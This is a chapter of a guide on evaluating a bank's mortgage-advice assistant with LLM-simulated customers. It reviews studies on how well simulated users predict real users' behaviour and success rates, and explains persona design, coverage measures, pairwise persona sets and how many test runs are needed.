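A detail belongs in a persona if it can change a message, a disclosure or a decision in the task. One of the test tasks by Lv and colleagues, about repaying a mortgage early, contains a detail that clearly qualifies: the user says the interest rate is 3.95%, but the formula in their contract gives 4.35%, and the assistant has to notice the discrepancy. The table applies the same criterion to some details the bank might consider for its novice.

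| Detail | What it can change | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the mortgage rate is 3%, though the statement says 5% | The decision, since saving at 3.5% would then look better | Yes |
| Won't say how much they have saved until the assistant explains why it matters | When the £15,000 comes up, if at all | Yes |
| Writes no more than 20 words at a time | How many facts fit into each message | Yes |
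| Has a 15-year-old boiler | Whether they mention a likely expense, and whether they agree to keep some savings | Yes, for every persona, because it is a fact about the household |
| Makes spelling mistakes | The look of the messages | Only to test whether the assistant copes with them |
| Grew up in Leeds and likes hiking | Nothing in this task | No |

The bank can check these guesses by running the same task with the detail, without it and with its opposite. If the detail matters, the three sets of conversations should differ more than repeated runs with an identical persona do. If they don't, a reader should check whether the simulated customer showed the trait. If a customer described as "terse" writes 60-word messages, the persona needs a clearer instruction, such as a word limit. If the customer did write short messages but the facts disclosed and the advice given didn't change, the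 bank can remove the detail.

Testers should repeat the check with every version of the assistant they want to compare, because different versions may require different details in the persona. For example, whether this is the customer's first mortgage may seem irrelevant while the assistant uses plain language. But if a new version uses terms like "ERC-free allowances", the model playing the customer may start responding like someone who has had three mortgages. The persona then needs a line stating that this is the customer's first.

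## How well simulated users predict real ones

A simulated customer can follow its persona perfectly and still mislead the bank about its real customers. *Predictive validity* is the extent to which results with simulated users hold for real ones, and it can mean three different things:

- simulated users write and behave like people
- assistants succeed as often with simulated users as with people
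- simulated users put several assistants in the same order as people do.

A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose version A of the bank's assistant gives good advice to 60% of real customers and version B to 70%. If simulated customers are more patient than real ones and this raises both figures by 15 points, the bank will measure 75% and 85%. Both rates are too high, but the bank will still correctly rank B above A.

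Now suppose version A asks eight questions before giving any advice. Many real customers leave halfway through, but simulated customers answer all eight, so the simulation overstates A's score by 25 points and B's by only 5. The bank measures 85% for A and 75% for B and launches A, although the scores with real customers would be 60% for A and 70% for B.

In symbols, let $h_a$ be assistant $a$'s success rate with people and $s_a$ its rate with simulated users:

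$$s_a = h_a + b_a$$

Simulated users give the right rate for an assistant only if the error $b_a$ is zero, but they still rank assistants correctly as long as $b_a$ is about the same for all of them. An unrealistic writing style affects the rate or the ranking only if it changes what the assistant does or how the conversation ends.

### Customers played by 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout. Three separate groups of people each covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from each other.

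They compared four kinds of behaviour:

- communication style, such as message length and politeness
- how much information users give, and how early
- how often users express doubt, ask questions or question what the assistant says
- signs of reacting to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Software counted features of the messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, the match is

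$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Three words or fewer made up 29% of real users' messages but only 1% of those GPT-4o wrote when simulating users, a similarity score of about 7 out of 100. Real users were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%.

An overall index averages the four behaviours with two other measures of how closely simulated users match people: the assistant's success rates and the users' ratings of the assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The table shows four of the simulators. The gap in success rates is an average over tasks of different difficulty, and a smaller gap is better.

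| Who played the customer | Communication style | Reaction to errors | Gap in success rates (points) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 56.3 | 11.7 | 71.1 |

Of these four models, GPT-4o wrote the least like a person, but its success rates differed from people's only slightly more than two groups of people's rates differed from each other. GPT-5.1 matched people's reactions to errors much better, but its success rates were the furthest from theirs. A bank that chose its simulator by reading transcripts could easily pick one that predicts success rates poorly.

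Overall, the assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because the simulated customers give complete information early and cooperate when the assistant makes a mistake.

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT family. Training models to imitate users or human behaviour didn't solve the problem either. Four models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall.

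The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study by revealing information gradually, expressing uncertainty, pushing back and showing frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't tell its simulated novice to be hesitant without checking how hesitant its customers are.

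### What users reveal about themselves

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with people who had used chatbots for their own purposes. They took about 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, including finance and health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Their eight dimensions of realism are:

- **intent:** what the user asks for at each step
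- **feedback:** whether they praise, complain or ask for another attempt
- **emotion:** which feelings they express
- **identity:** what they disclose about their life, health and relationships
- **knowledge:** what they seem to know and not know
- **length:** how many words and messages they write
- **language:** how readable and varied their writing is
- **error:** how many mistakes, such as grammatical ones, they make.

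Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on prompts averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, gave more positive feedback than real users and disclosed more about themselves. Three models were each given two kinds of persona. One was just "a human user", and the other was written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The tailored personas made all three models wordier and their personal disclosures less like those of real users. If the bank gives its simulated novice a family and a job, the model may mention both without being asked.

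A model listed what each user seemed to know and not know, based on their conversation. For instance, someone who asks how to manage diabetes knows that it needs managing but not how. The lists for simulated and real users were most alike in job applications and brand names, and less alike in general health, where real users' knowledge was richer and more specific.

This measure would be a weak check on the bank's simulated novice because it scores how similar the statements are in meaning. "Knows what an early repayment charge is" may score as very similar to "doesn't know what an early repayment charge is". The bank would do better to count how many customers mention the charge first.

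Simulated users also approach tasks differently from real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human conversations with 1,856 simulated ones about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. In every area except gifts, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people worked step by step.

### Whether users react to the right things

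A simulated user can push back on the wrong occasions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied 1,777 real conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. Real users pushed back in their next message 20.5% of the time after a disagreement and 8.2% of the time after an agreement. GPT-6 Luna, continuing the same conversations as the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

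Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a user's belief that a judge model considered wrong, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Luna therefore often argued against the position of the user it was playing. In one case, a user claimed that black holes evaporate before anything can fall in, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

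This is another form of competence leakage, and it could easily spoil the bank's test. Suppose the novice believes that early repayment is always free and the assistant wrongly agrees. A real customer would probably be pleased, but if the simulated customer objects, the assistant gets a chance to correct itself.

Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its behaviour after a disagreement in roughly the way people did, but pushed back about twice as often overall. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced how often it corrected its own side from 57% of the time to 41%, but barely changed how often it disputed an assistant's mistaken disagreement.

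### Success rates in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users predict success equally well for different groups of people. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o played both the assistant and the simulated users.

The assistant completed 45.2% of tasks with US participants and 50.0% with simulated users. These overall rates were close because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and the errors largely cancelled out. On tasks that the assistant never completed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the participants. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them.

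To capture this, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with people and simulated users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

The error was 15.1 points for US participants. Part of it comes from the method, because the same five simulated runs determined both a task's level and its simulated success rate. If simulated users complete a task 10% of the time on average, there is a 59% chance that all five runs fail, which would put the task in the 0% group. This affects the size of the error more than the comparison between participant groups, because every group did the same tasks.

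| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 11.7 | 50.6% |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 20.3 | 39.4% |
| *Aged 18 to 34 only:* | | |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

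Simulated users represented Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) worst. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the assistant succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers but only 33.4% of AAVE speakers, a group of just 22 people. The study can't separate dialect from race, because one group was entirely White and the other entirely Black. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

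Telling the simulator where its character came from did not reliably reduce calibration error. An Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyans by 8.6. The choice of simulator model also affected results, as the same assistant completed 67.0% of all 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

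The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated ones. The user was mainly responsible for 62% of the real failures but 40% of the simulated ones, where the assistant was more often at fault. A bank that relied on simulation might therefore fix many of its assistant's mistakes without learning how often customers misread a question or leave out a figure.

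### Patients who had the right answer in front of them

The most direct test of whether simulated users predict novices' difficulties comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined having the symptoms described in a written case. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant.

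Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which received the same cases and consulted the same three assistants.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
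| Simulated patients using the assistants | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants using the assistants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with an assistant were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions. Simulated patients did much better than participants at both tasks. They chose the level of care about as well as the assistants did alone.

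The simulation also predicted poorly which cases real users would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and assistant, simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Bean and colleagues used simulated success on each case to predict human success. A slope of 1 would mean that human success rose point for point with simulated success. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing the level of care and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten cases per assistant, but they give no reason to trust the simulation to predict human results.

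In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The assistants still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many participants didn't use it. The assistants typically suggested about two conditions, of which only a third were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

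A judge who scores only what the assistant wrote will miss this second difficulty. By that standard, the assistants succeeded about twice as often as the people using them. The bank's judge could likewise give full marks to a conversation in which the assistant recommends keeping £7,500, even if the customer then overpays with £12,000 because the assistant also mentioned that figure.

The personas for the simulated patients were also very basic. Their instructions included the line "You do not have any medical knowledge" but nothing about what a patient would fail to mention or how they might misunderstand an answer. The models date from 2024. A persona like the bank's longest one might have behaved more like the participants, but the study didn't test one.

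### Copies of individual people

A simulator may do better if it copies a particular person. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks, such as finding a monitor or an outfit for a wedding. Each person had first answered a long survey about their background, personality and shopping habits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then played a "digital twin" of each participant and did the same tasks.

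The twins sent about as many messages per session as the people did (2.1 against 1.9). Their decisions on whether to buy also closely matched the people's, scoring 0.9 out of 1. That score means little, because every participant picked a product, so a program that always bought something would have scored at least as well. The twins took very different routes through the shop, looked at more recommendations than the people did, and chose the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases.

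Expecting a simulated user to choose exactly the same product as a real one is a harsh test, since the real user might choose differently a week later. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer comparison because it also measured how consistent people were with themselves. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and judged them, and GPT-4o simulated each person. The simulated users' individual judgements matched those of the real people far less well than each person's own judgements matched each other. The simulated users also talked about different subjects from the real people and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen.

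Even so, the twins ranked the four models in roughly the right order. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so the bank could learn which of two assistants customers prefer even if it can't predict what any one customer will do.

### Ranking without realism

Simulated users have been most accurate at ranking assistants. SimulatorArena's simulated students reproduced people's ranking of nine AI tutors almost perfectly, even when the simulated students' messages were nearly six times as long as real students' messages. KnowSim's results matched people's in about three quarters of its comparisons.

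Research on search engines also distinguishes between ranking systems correctly and behaving realistically. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 systems by a simulated searcher's satisfaction and got roughly the official order. The rank correlation was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs were in the right order. The plausible range for the correlation was wide (0.30 to 0.90). In a different test, with ten systems and no persona, the correlation was still 0.56. The researchers attribute the ranking to the model's ability to judge whether a result is relevant, and the realistic behaviour to the persona.

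In *SimEval-IR* (2026), simulators that behaved more like real searchers ranked systems somewhat better. Across two datasets, measures of realism correlated with correct ranking at strengths of 0.22 to 0.43, so even the best measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. In one dataset alone, the correlations reached 0.75.

These results are less reassuring for the bank than they look. Unlike the relevance of a search result, the quality of mortgage advice depends on what the customer discloses. Rankings are also easiest to reproduce when the assistants differ a lot. Two versions of the same assistant may differ by only a few points, so a small difference in how simulated customers treat them could reverse their order.

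### Why test with simulated users at all

Simulation is cheap enough to repeat after every change. The bank can also run the same case a hundred times to find a rare failure, or test a change on simulated customers before exposing real ones to it.

Simulated users can expose a real failure even when the estimate of how often it happens is wrong. Suppose a simulated novice writes two ordinary messages and the bank's assistant recommends overpaying with £12,000 without asking about other savings. The transcript shows that the assistant can make this mistake. Before fixing it, the bank only needs to check that a real customer could have written those messages, and that the simulated one didn't invent a fact or contradict its fact sheet. It doesn't need to know whether the mistake would affect 2% or 20% of customers.

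In the medical study, simulated patients who consulted the assistants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while the assistants alone named one in 94.9%. A developer with no human participants would have learned that performance drops a lot when patients consult the assistants, but not how large the drop is with real patients.

A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because simulated customers tend to be easier than real ones. But the bank can't treat the success rate with simulated customers as an upper limit on the rate with real ones, because people did better than simulated users on the hardest shop tasks.

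### What to calibrate on people before reporting a rate

To report that its assistant succeeds with, say, 80% of novices, the bank first has to compare simulated novices with real ones. It should measure the behaviours that change the outcome:

- how many of the important facts customers give before the assistant asks
- how often they object when the assistant is right, and when it is wrong
- how often they leave before they get the advice, and at what point
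- what they decide to do with the £15,000 afterwards.

Paid participants can provide most of this, but they quit less often than real users do, because people who are paid to finish a task usually finish it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote its own version of the customer's next message. Another model rated how close the real and simulated customers were to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding).

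The simulator's figures were 0.09 too high for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Real customers who weren't interested stalled the agent, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly made simulated buyers seem too reluctant. The bank therefore needs records from a small trial with its own customers to find out when they give up.

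The scoring also needs checking. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. Customers can be wrong about financial advice, so a mortgage adviser should read a sample of the cases where the customer and the judge disagree.

The bank doesn't have to repeat every simulated test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard tasks. The bank could then correct the simulated rate:

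$$\text{estimated rate} = s_{\text{all}} + (h_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{both}})$$

Here $s_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated success rate over all cases, and $h_{\text{both}}$ and $s_{\text{both}}$ are the human and simulated rates on the cases that both groups did. Suppose simulated novices succeed in 82% of 400 mortgage cases. On 40 of those cases, they succeed 80% of the time and 120 real novices succeed 58% of the time. The estimated success rate for real novices over all 400 cases is 82 + (58 − 80) = 60%. With 120 people, chance alone could move this estimate by about 9 points in either direction.

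The bank should make this correction separately for novices, experts, and any other group of customers the simulator may represent badly. A single correction could hide large errors that cancel out, as they did in the shop tasks.

The correction also needs a test on new customers and new cases, a point *Wrong Together* (2026) makes about simulated estimates in general. Running several simulators isn't a substitute for this test, because they can agree and still share the same error. If the bank changes the model that plays its customers, it has to compare the new model with people again.

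## Choosing a set of personas that covers likely failures

A set of tests can reveal a failure only if at least one conversation gives the assistant a chance to fail in that way. Suppose the bank's assistant gives bad advice to customers whose fixed deal has just ended. The bank could test with 50 personas and never find out, because its test customer always has a year of the deal left.

*Coverage* is how much of what matters a set of test conversations reaches. The bank has three things to cover:

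- **users**, such as novices who give facts only when asked, experts who dispute the advice and people who find English difficult
- **situations**, such as a fixed deal that has ended, savings the customer can't withdraw yet or an expensive credit card debt
- **kinds of failure**, such as not asking about other savings, quoting the wrong charge or giving in to a bad argument.

The simplest measure is to list the items of each kind and count how many the conversations reached:

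$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{items reached}}{\text{items listed}}$$

If testers list eight kinds of failure and the persona bank's transcripts contain an opportunity for six of them, coverage is 75%. Testers should count opportunities rather than actual failures, because otherwise fixing the assistant would lower coverage. Even 100% coverage means only that the tests reached everything on the list, which may omit the most damaging failure because nobody thought of it.

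Yu measures coverage from the assistant's actions, which requires no list of failures. One of her measures is the entropy of the assistant's tool use, which is higher when the assistant uses its tools more evenly. If $p_i$ is the share of look-ups that go to tool $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If 90% of the bank assistant's look-ups are for savings rates and 10% are for repayment charges, the entropy is 0.47, compared with 1 for an even split. Yu also measures how the assistant moves from one tool to the next and how much whole conversations differ. These measures would quickly show that the tests rarely make the assistant look up a repayment charge, but they wouldn't detect that the assistant failed to ask about other savings, because asking a question doesn't use a tool.

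### Different names, same conversation

The number of personas is a poor measure of how many kinds of user a test covers, because a model can simulate much the same user from several different descriptions.

*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) describes each simulated customer with 23 traits, including age, patience and frustration. With four levels of clarity for the opening message, these traits allow about six trillion combinations. In practice, the researchers start from eight named profiles and vary the 12 behavioural traits slightly at random. Near-duplicates made up 12.4% of opening messages with the smallest variation they tried and 3.1% with the amount they chose. Even with the chosen amount, only about 15% of the traits, fewer than two of the 12, moved to a different level (low, medium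 or high), so most of these customers behave much like one of the eight profiles.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this problem *persona collapse*. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had every persona take a 44-question personality test. One model, trained specifically for role-play, chose the middle answer 84% of the time. The researchers compared the simulated answers with those of 2,058 people in the US, using three measures:

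- **coverage:** the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona close to them
- **uniformity:** whether the personas are spread out or bunched together
- **complexity:** in how many independent ways the personas vary.

Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. The model with the highest coverage had only half the complexity of the human answers (7.3 against 14.4), so its personas' traits tended to vary together. The bank's set would have the same weakness if every simulated novice were also polite, hesitant and trusting, because none of its sceptics would be novices.

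Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage very little. Having models follow their personas more faithfully didn't solve the problem either. In the most faithful models, personas with high and low levels of a trait were more than six standard deviations apart, although a gap of two already counts as huge in research on people.

The bank's simulator may do better, because Xiao and colleagues used a questionnaire rather than conversations and tested mostly small open models. But *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think* also describes low variation in how simulated users behave. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) suggests that adding detail to personas may not help. As the researchers added attributes, the models' internal representations of the personas moved closer together. Simple personas also predicted reactions to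 adverts and emails better than detailed, expert-designed ones.

The bank should therefore count personas by what they do in the transcripts: when they mention the £15,000, whether they question the advice, and when they leave. Two personas that match on all three count as one. If the assistant also answers the phone, the bank should repeat the check on phone calls, because a persona may work in one format but not another. In *AgentPersonaBench*, which tests traits in four kinds of interaction, simulated users passed all four only 38% to 64% of the time.

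### Starting from what can go wrong

One way to build a set is to list the suspected failures and then look for personas that would trigger them. Zhang and colleagues did this with *greedy set cover*, which picks the persona that could trigger the most failures on the list, then the one that could trigger the most of those remaining, and so on until every failure has a persona that could trigger it.

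Suppose the bank suspects that its assistant may:

1. forget to ask about other savings
2. leave the early repayment charge unexplained
3. take too long to give a recommendation
4. agree with a customer's false belief
5. drop correct advice when the customer objects.

A patient novice could trigger the first two failures, a novice in a hurry the first three, and a confident customer with a false belief the last two. The method selects the hurried novice and then the confident customer, so two personas should cover all five failures. But the hurried novice may leave before the assistant can explain the charge, in which case the bank would also need the patient novice.

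Zhang and colleagues used ten difficult personas, aimed at five kinds of failure, to choose a design for an assistant that deals with sellers. A basic assistant failed with 61% of these personas, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50%. Designs that tracked an estimate of the current state reached the goal in 75% to 77% of cases. Their advantage over the basic design was about 37 points whether the underlying model was weak or strong, so the personas had exposed a weakness in the basic design.

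The researchers also checked whether their seven personality settings worked. They paired settings with measured behaviours, and in 41% of the pairs the setting had a large effect on the behaviour. But the behaviour changed steadily as the setting increased in only 19% of the pairs. A customer with "medium" patience may therefore behave just like an impatient one, which is a good reason to use two clearly different levels instead of five.

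*SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the assistant is supposed to do rather than from a list of suspected failures, which would leave out any that nobody suspected. A model turns each of the assistant's abilities into a customer's goal, such as comparing two products. For each goal, the software picks a relevant piece of the company's product information, preferring one it hasn't used yet, and creates a customer who might need it. The customer's traits come partly from an *ideal customer profile*, a marketing description of the company's most valuable kind of customer, including their industry and budget.

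This approach was tested on a robotics company's sales assistant and an online shop's assistant, with 150 conversations per version. A judge model scored every reply, and another step combined the bad replies into a list of distinct errors.

| Simulated customers | Errors in the sales assistant | Errors in the shopping assistant | Different words used with the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.6 | 18.0 | 1,034 |
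| Without the ideal customer profile | 29.0 | 14.4 | 1,011 |
| Without product information | 13.6 | 13.0 | 973 |

Giving the simulated customers product information nearly tripled the number of errors found in the sales assistant, but increased the customers' vocabulary by only 6%. Varied wording therefore appears to be a poor guide to how many errors a test will find.

In one conversation, a farming customer asked whether a delivery robot could work outdoors and how long it took to charge. The assistant said the robot was designed for outdoor use and charged in three hours, but the robot is mainly for indoor use and takes five and a half hours to charge. The question about outdoor use came from the customer's profile, and the one about charging came from the product information.

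The simulated novice shouldn't see the bank's mortgage documents, but the bank can use them to choose the novice's situation. For example, if a charge works differently for people who are moving house, the bank can simulate a novice who mentions in passing that they hope to move in the spring.

An ideal customer profile is less suitable for the bank, because first-time buyers with small savings aren't its most valuable customers but can lose the most from bad advice. Shea and colleagues say they use customer traits mainly to stress-test the assistant, not to represent a population. The error counts are approximate. The model's lists matched those of human experts only about three quarters of the time, and the researchers repeated the search for errors five times on the same conversations, so we don't know how much the totals would change with new conversations.

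Simulating uncooperative users is another way to provoke failures. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) had GPT-4o write standard and uncooperative personas, then used both to test two assistants. They counted breakdowns, which are replies that make it hard to continue the conversation smoothly.

| Per ten conversations | Standard users | Uncooperative users |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting assistant: breakdowns | 4.2 | 30.8 |
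| Goal-setting assistant: kinds of breakdown | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| Tourist assistant: breakdowns | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| Tourist assistant: kinds of breakdown | 14.4 | 15.6 |

The uncooperative users caused many more breakdowns with the goal-setting assistant but made little difference to the tourist assistant, which already broke down often with ordinary users. Breakdowns per conversation with the goal-setting assistant rose about sevenfold, but the conversations also grew from 16 replies to 23, so breakdowns per reply rose about fivefold.

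A model counted the breakdowns, and it misjudged about a third of replies in a separate test on English conversations. The researchers didn't study which traits caused the breakdowns, so the bank can't use their results to decide what kind of difficult customer to write. It may also be unfair to count some failures against the assistant. Mayr and colleagues had to specify that the tourist assistant couldn't describe hotel room amenities, because the simulated users kept asking about them.

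### Starting from how people differ

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues search for a set of personas that behaves like a sample of real users. Their method, Persona Policies, leaves the task and the customer's facts unchanged and adds instructions about how the customer communicates. A program chooses ten combinations of behaviours, such as being terse or sceptical, and then writes a detailed persona for each.

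The personas talk to an assistant, and software reduces the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. A model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, and another model rewrites the program. This repeats up to 70 times.

The score combines two measures. *Human-likeness* is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the 19 numbers come from a person. *Coverage* compares the simulated conversations with recorded human ones. Let $d_{h \to s}$ be the average distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, $d_{s \to h}$ the average distance in the other direction, and $d_h$ the average distance between two human conversations. Then

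$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_{h \to s} + d_{s \to h}}{2\,d_h}\right)$$

The first distance grows when the set leaves out a kind of person, and the second grows when a persona behaves unlike any real person. The table shows the results for shopping tasks with one of the three simulator models.

| Simulated users | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.11 | 0.05 |
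| Ten personas from a single request to a model | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Persona Policies before the search | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Persona Policies after the search | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Real users | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Before the search, the ten carefully written personas covered no more human behaviour than having no persona. The search replaced general descriptions such as "ambiguous" with rules such as giving only one requested detail at a time.

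The search optimized these two scores directly, so an improvement was expected. Human ratings are a more independent check. In a test with another simulator model, raters judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator.

The method measures how varied the personas' behaviour is, but not whether they find more faults. The 19 numbers describe how people communicate, so the bank could get a high score with ten novices who all know about early repayment charges. The bank would also need recordings of real customers, which it doesn't have before launch.

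A team without recordings could begin with a few handwritten personas. In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2026) wrote ten for each of two Japanese interview systems, one about travel and one about sweets. GPT-4o used them as examples to write 100 more. Simulated users with the new personas mentioned 19% more distinct content words in the travel interviews and 26% more in the sweets interviews than when the researchers reused the original ten.

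The researchers also tried adding traits. Making half of the users long-winded and half concise more than doubled the spread of message lengths. Whether users treated the system as a person or as an object made almost no difference.

Nakano and colleagues measured only how much the wording varied. They argue that more varied messages should uncover more problems, but they leave this for future work. They did find that long-winded users drifted into small talk, and that the system often failed to get the information it needed from them. The users' behaviour, rather than their larger vocabulary, exposed this problem.

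| Method | What a team needs first | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shea and colleagues | Product information and a list of the assistant's abilities | Varied wording and faults found |
| Zhang and colleagues | A list of suspected failures and some business data | Varied behaviour and faults found |
| Mayr and colleagues | A short description of the assistant | Varied wording and faults found |
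| Chopra and colleagues | Recordings of real users | Varied behaviour |
| Nakano and colleagues | About ten handwritten personas | Varied wording |

The number of faults found is closest to what the bank wants to know, but a low number could mean that the personas are weak or that the assistant is good. To tell which, the bank could break a copy of its assistant on purpose, for example by deleting the instruction to ask about other savings, and see which personas expose the fault. Nakano and colleagues considered testing with a faulty system but worried that one problem would ruin the rest of the conversation. Planting one fault at a time would reduce that risk.

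### Nine personas instead of 36

Some failures happen only when two traits occur together. In the PayPal study, when the opening message was simple, the assistant reached the goal with 72% of tech-savvy customers and 61% of error-prone ones, a gap of 11 points. When the opening was vague, the rates were 55% and 37%, a gap of 18 points. Khedar and colleagues treat the two effects as independent, but these figures suggest that vagueness does more damage when the customer also makes mistakes.

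Suppose the bank wants to vary four traits:

- **expertise:** novice, intermediate or expert
- **disclosure:** volunteers facts, gives them when asked, or wants a reason first
- **patience:** patient or impatient
- **language:** fluent or limited English.

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Nine personas are enough to include every pair of values at least once:

| | Expertise | Disclosure | Patience | English |
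|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice | Volunteers | Patient | Fluent |
| 2 | Novice | When asked | Impatient | Limited |
| 3 | Novice | Wants a reason | Impatient | Fluent |
| 4 | Intermediate | Volunteers | Impatient | Fluent |
| 5 | Intermediate | When asked | Patient | Fluent |
| 6 | Intermediate | Wants a reason | Impatient | Limited |
| 7 | Expert | Volunteers | Impatient | Limited |
| 8 | Expert | When asked | Impatient | Fluent |
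| 9 | Expert | Wants a reason | Patient | Limited |

The bank needs at least nine personas because expertise and disclosure alone form nine pairs. It can check any other pair in the table. Patient customers with limited English, for example, appear only as persona 9.

The nine personas include all 37 pairs but only 36 of the 60 possible combinations of three values. The missing combinations include the patient novice who gives facts when asked, who is probably one of the bank's most common customers, so the bank should add that persona by hand. It should also remove combinations that make no sense and check that the simulated users show each trait. If they don't act impatient when instructed to, for example, the set covers fewer pairs than the table shows.

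This set is for finding failures. To measure the effect of expertise alone, the bank still needs its four matched personas.

### How often to run each persona

A failure that happens in only some conversations may not appear the first time. If it has probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a failure happens in 5% of runs, ten runs give only a 40% chance of seeing it at least once. The bank needs 59 runs for a 95% chance, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the failure happens in 1% of runs, the bank needs 299 for the same chance.

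If the failure happens in 5% of conversations with one persona and never with the others, the bank has to run that persona 59 times. It doesn't know in advance which persona that is, so it needs 59 runs of each, or 531 conversations for a set of nine. A persona that makes a failure more likely can save a lot of testing. If a failure happens in 45% of conversations with one persona and never with the other eight, six runs of that persona are enough, even though the failure's average rate across the set is 5%.

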